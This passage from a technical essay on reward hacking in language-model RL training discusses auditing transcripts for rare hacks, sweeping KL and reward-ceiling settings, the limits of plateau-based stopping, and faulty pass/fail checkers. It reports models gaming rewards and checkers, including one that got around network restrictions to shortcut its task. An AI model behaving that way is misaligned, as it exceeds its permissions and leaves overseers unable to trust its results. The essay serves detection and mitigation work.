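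Some hacks are too rare for people to find by random reading. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that a model got around network restrictions to shortcut its task in about 0.01% of training episodes. A random sample would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of including one. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand, with the help of automatic summaries. Searching for suspicious cases takes less work, but it doesn't give an estimate of how often hacks occur. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found unprompted hacks in agent transcripts through unusual scores, keyword searches and manual review. People read 2,690 of the runs in its dataset. The *Avalon-M1* audits reconstruct the work behind the three best sessions in each environment every one to three days. With a bounded reward, hundreds of sessions may tie for best,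 so developers should choose which sessions to audit by raw score.

### Does quality hold up at other settings?

A single run can't show whether its KL coefficient, β, and its ceiling were good choices. Developers should repeat training at several values of each and plot independently measured quality against both. Fu and colleagues tested two KL coefficients with a fixed ceiling. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an online write-up, compares the hacking rates of a 32-billion-parameter model at coefficients of 0 and 0.02. Testing two values can show that the coefficient matters, but it can't locate the value where quality peaks.

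The spacing of the β values also matters. In the three-output example, a sweep that halves β at each step will land in the sigmoid's suitable range at least four times, because the top of that range is 19 times the bottom. The same sweep could miss the logarithm's suitable range completely, because the top of that range is only 1.4 times the bottom. For ceilings, the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of base-policy scores are reasonable starting values. I inferred the interpretations in this table from the earlier examples.

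| Pattern in independent quality | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Rises and then falls as β gets smaller | Hacks still earn more than good answers, or outnumber them at the ceiling |
| Keeps improving as the ceiling gets lower | Scores are unreliable even above the lowest ceiling tried |
| Falls as the ceiling gets lower | The limit is removing real differences in quality |
| Is the same at every ceiling | Few outputs reach the ceilings, or the optimiser ignores reward size |

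Aouad and colleagues' method of reweighting a pool of responses gives a first version of these plots without any training, but it misses rare hacks. A pool of 8,192 responses has less than a 1% chance of containing a one-in-a-million output. The method also can't show hacks that spread from one prompt to another during training. It is useful for discarding bad settings before the compute-intensive training runs. Each remaining setting needs more than one run, because the point at which hacking starts varies a lot by chance.

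### Stopping when the reward levels off

Fu and colleagues propose stopping training when the reward levels off. In their experiments with the sigmoid, the reward flattened while the win rate was still high. Developers already have the reward curve, so they could stop at about the right time without repeatedly running outside evaluations.

Stopping training only when the reward plateaus doesn't work if quality falls while the reward is still rising. In one of the paper's GRPO runs, on Llama 3.1 8B without a transform, the raw score rose between about step 1,700 and step 4,200 while the win rate fell from 68% to 52%. In the sigmoid run, the win rate also fell, to about 62%, while the raw score rose.

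Hacking can also produce a plateau, because a bounded reward must eventually level off however the policy earns it. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, for example, the checker ended up accepting nearly every answer, although few were correct. A sigmoid reward's curve also flattens rather late. Fu and colleagues' reward model stopped matching the judge at a win probability of 0.8. At that point a sigmoid reward has made only 60% of its possible gain over the reference, so its curve may still look steep.

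*Predictable GRPO* (2026) compares the training reward with the reward on held-out prompts. In a healthy run the two level off together, and a held-out reward that lags behind is a sign of hacking. The held-out reward lagged throughout for two of the models, both trained with four outputs per prompt. The paper measures the lag by the ratio of the two rates of improvement, which becomes meaningless once the training reward stops improving, so developers need to watch it before the plateau. If the same faulty checker scores both sets of prompts, a hack that works on all prompts will raise both rewards together without any lag. It is therefore still worth judging a sample of outputs from checkpoints on either side of the plateau, even when the two rewards level off together.

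### Which transform for which situation

On pass/fail tasks, the kind of error matters more than the scale, and a transform can't repair either random or systematic errors. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a theoretical result that training with a checker that makes random errors still produces the right policy if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Systematic false acceptances, however, can make training stall or collapse. In one study the paper cites, making half of the training checkers too permissive lowered true capability by 7 points.

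The table lists a transform and the most important check for each of four situations. The recommendations combine the published results with the reasoning above, and no experiment has compared all of them.

| Situation | Transform | Most important check |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by order only, such as best-of-n or a threshold | No order-preserving transform helps. Use a smaller n, or a clip with ties broken at random. | Quality of the selected outputs at several values of n |
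| KL-penalised training on a preference model | Sigmoid of the score minus a fixed reference score, or a clip at a fixed limit | Raw score beside win rate, and quality at several values of β |
| True value is itself heavy-tailed, as with trading profits | Rescale for stability. Set any upper limit above the largest genuine gain, and leave losses at full size. | Whether the largest rewards match real outcomes |
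| Pass/fail task | None. Repair the checker and hide the tests where possible. | Judged sample of passing outputs, spread over many tasks |
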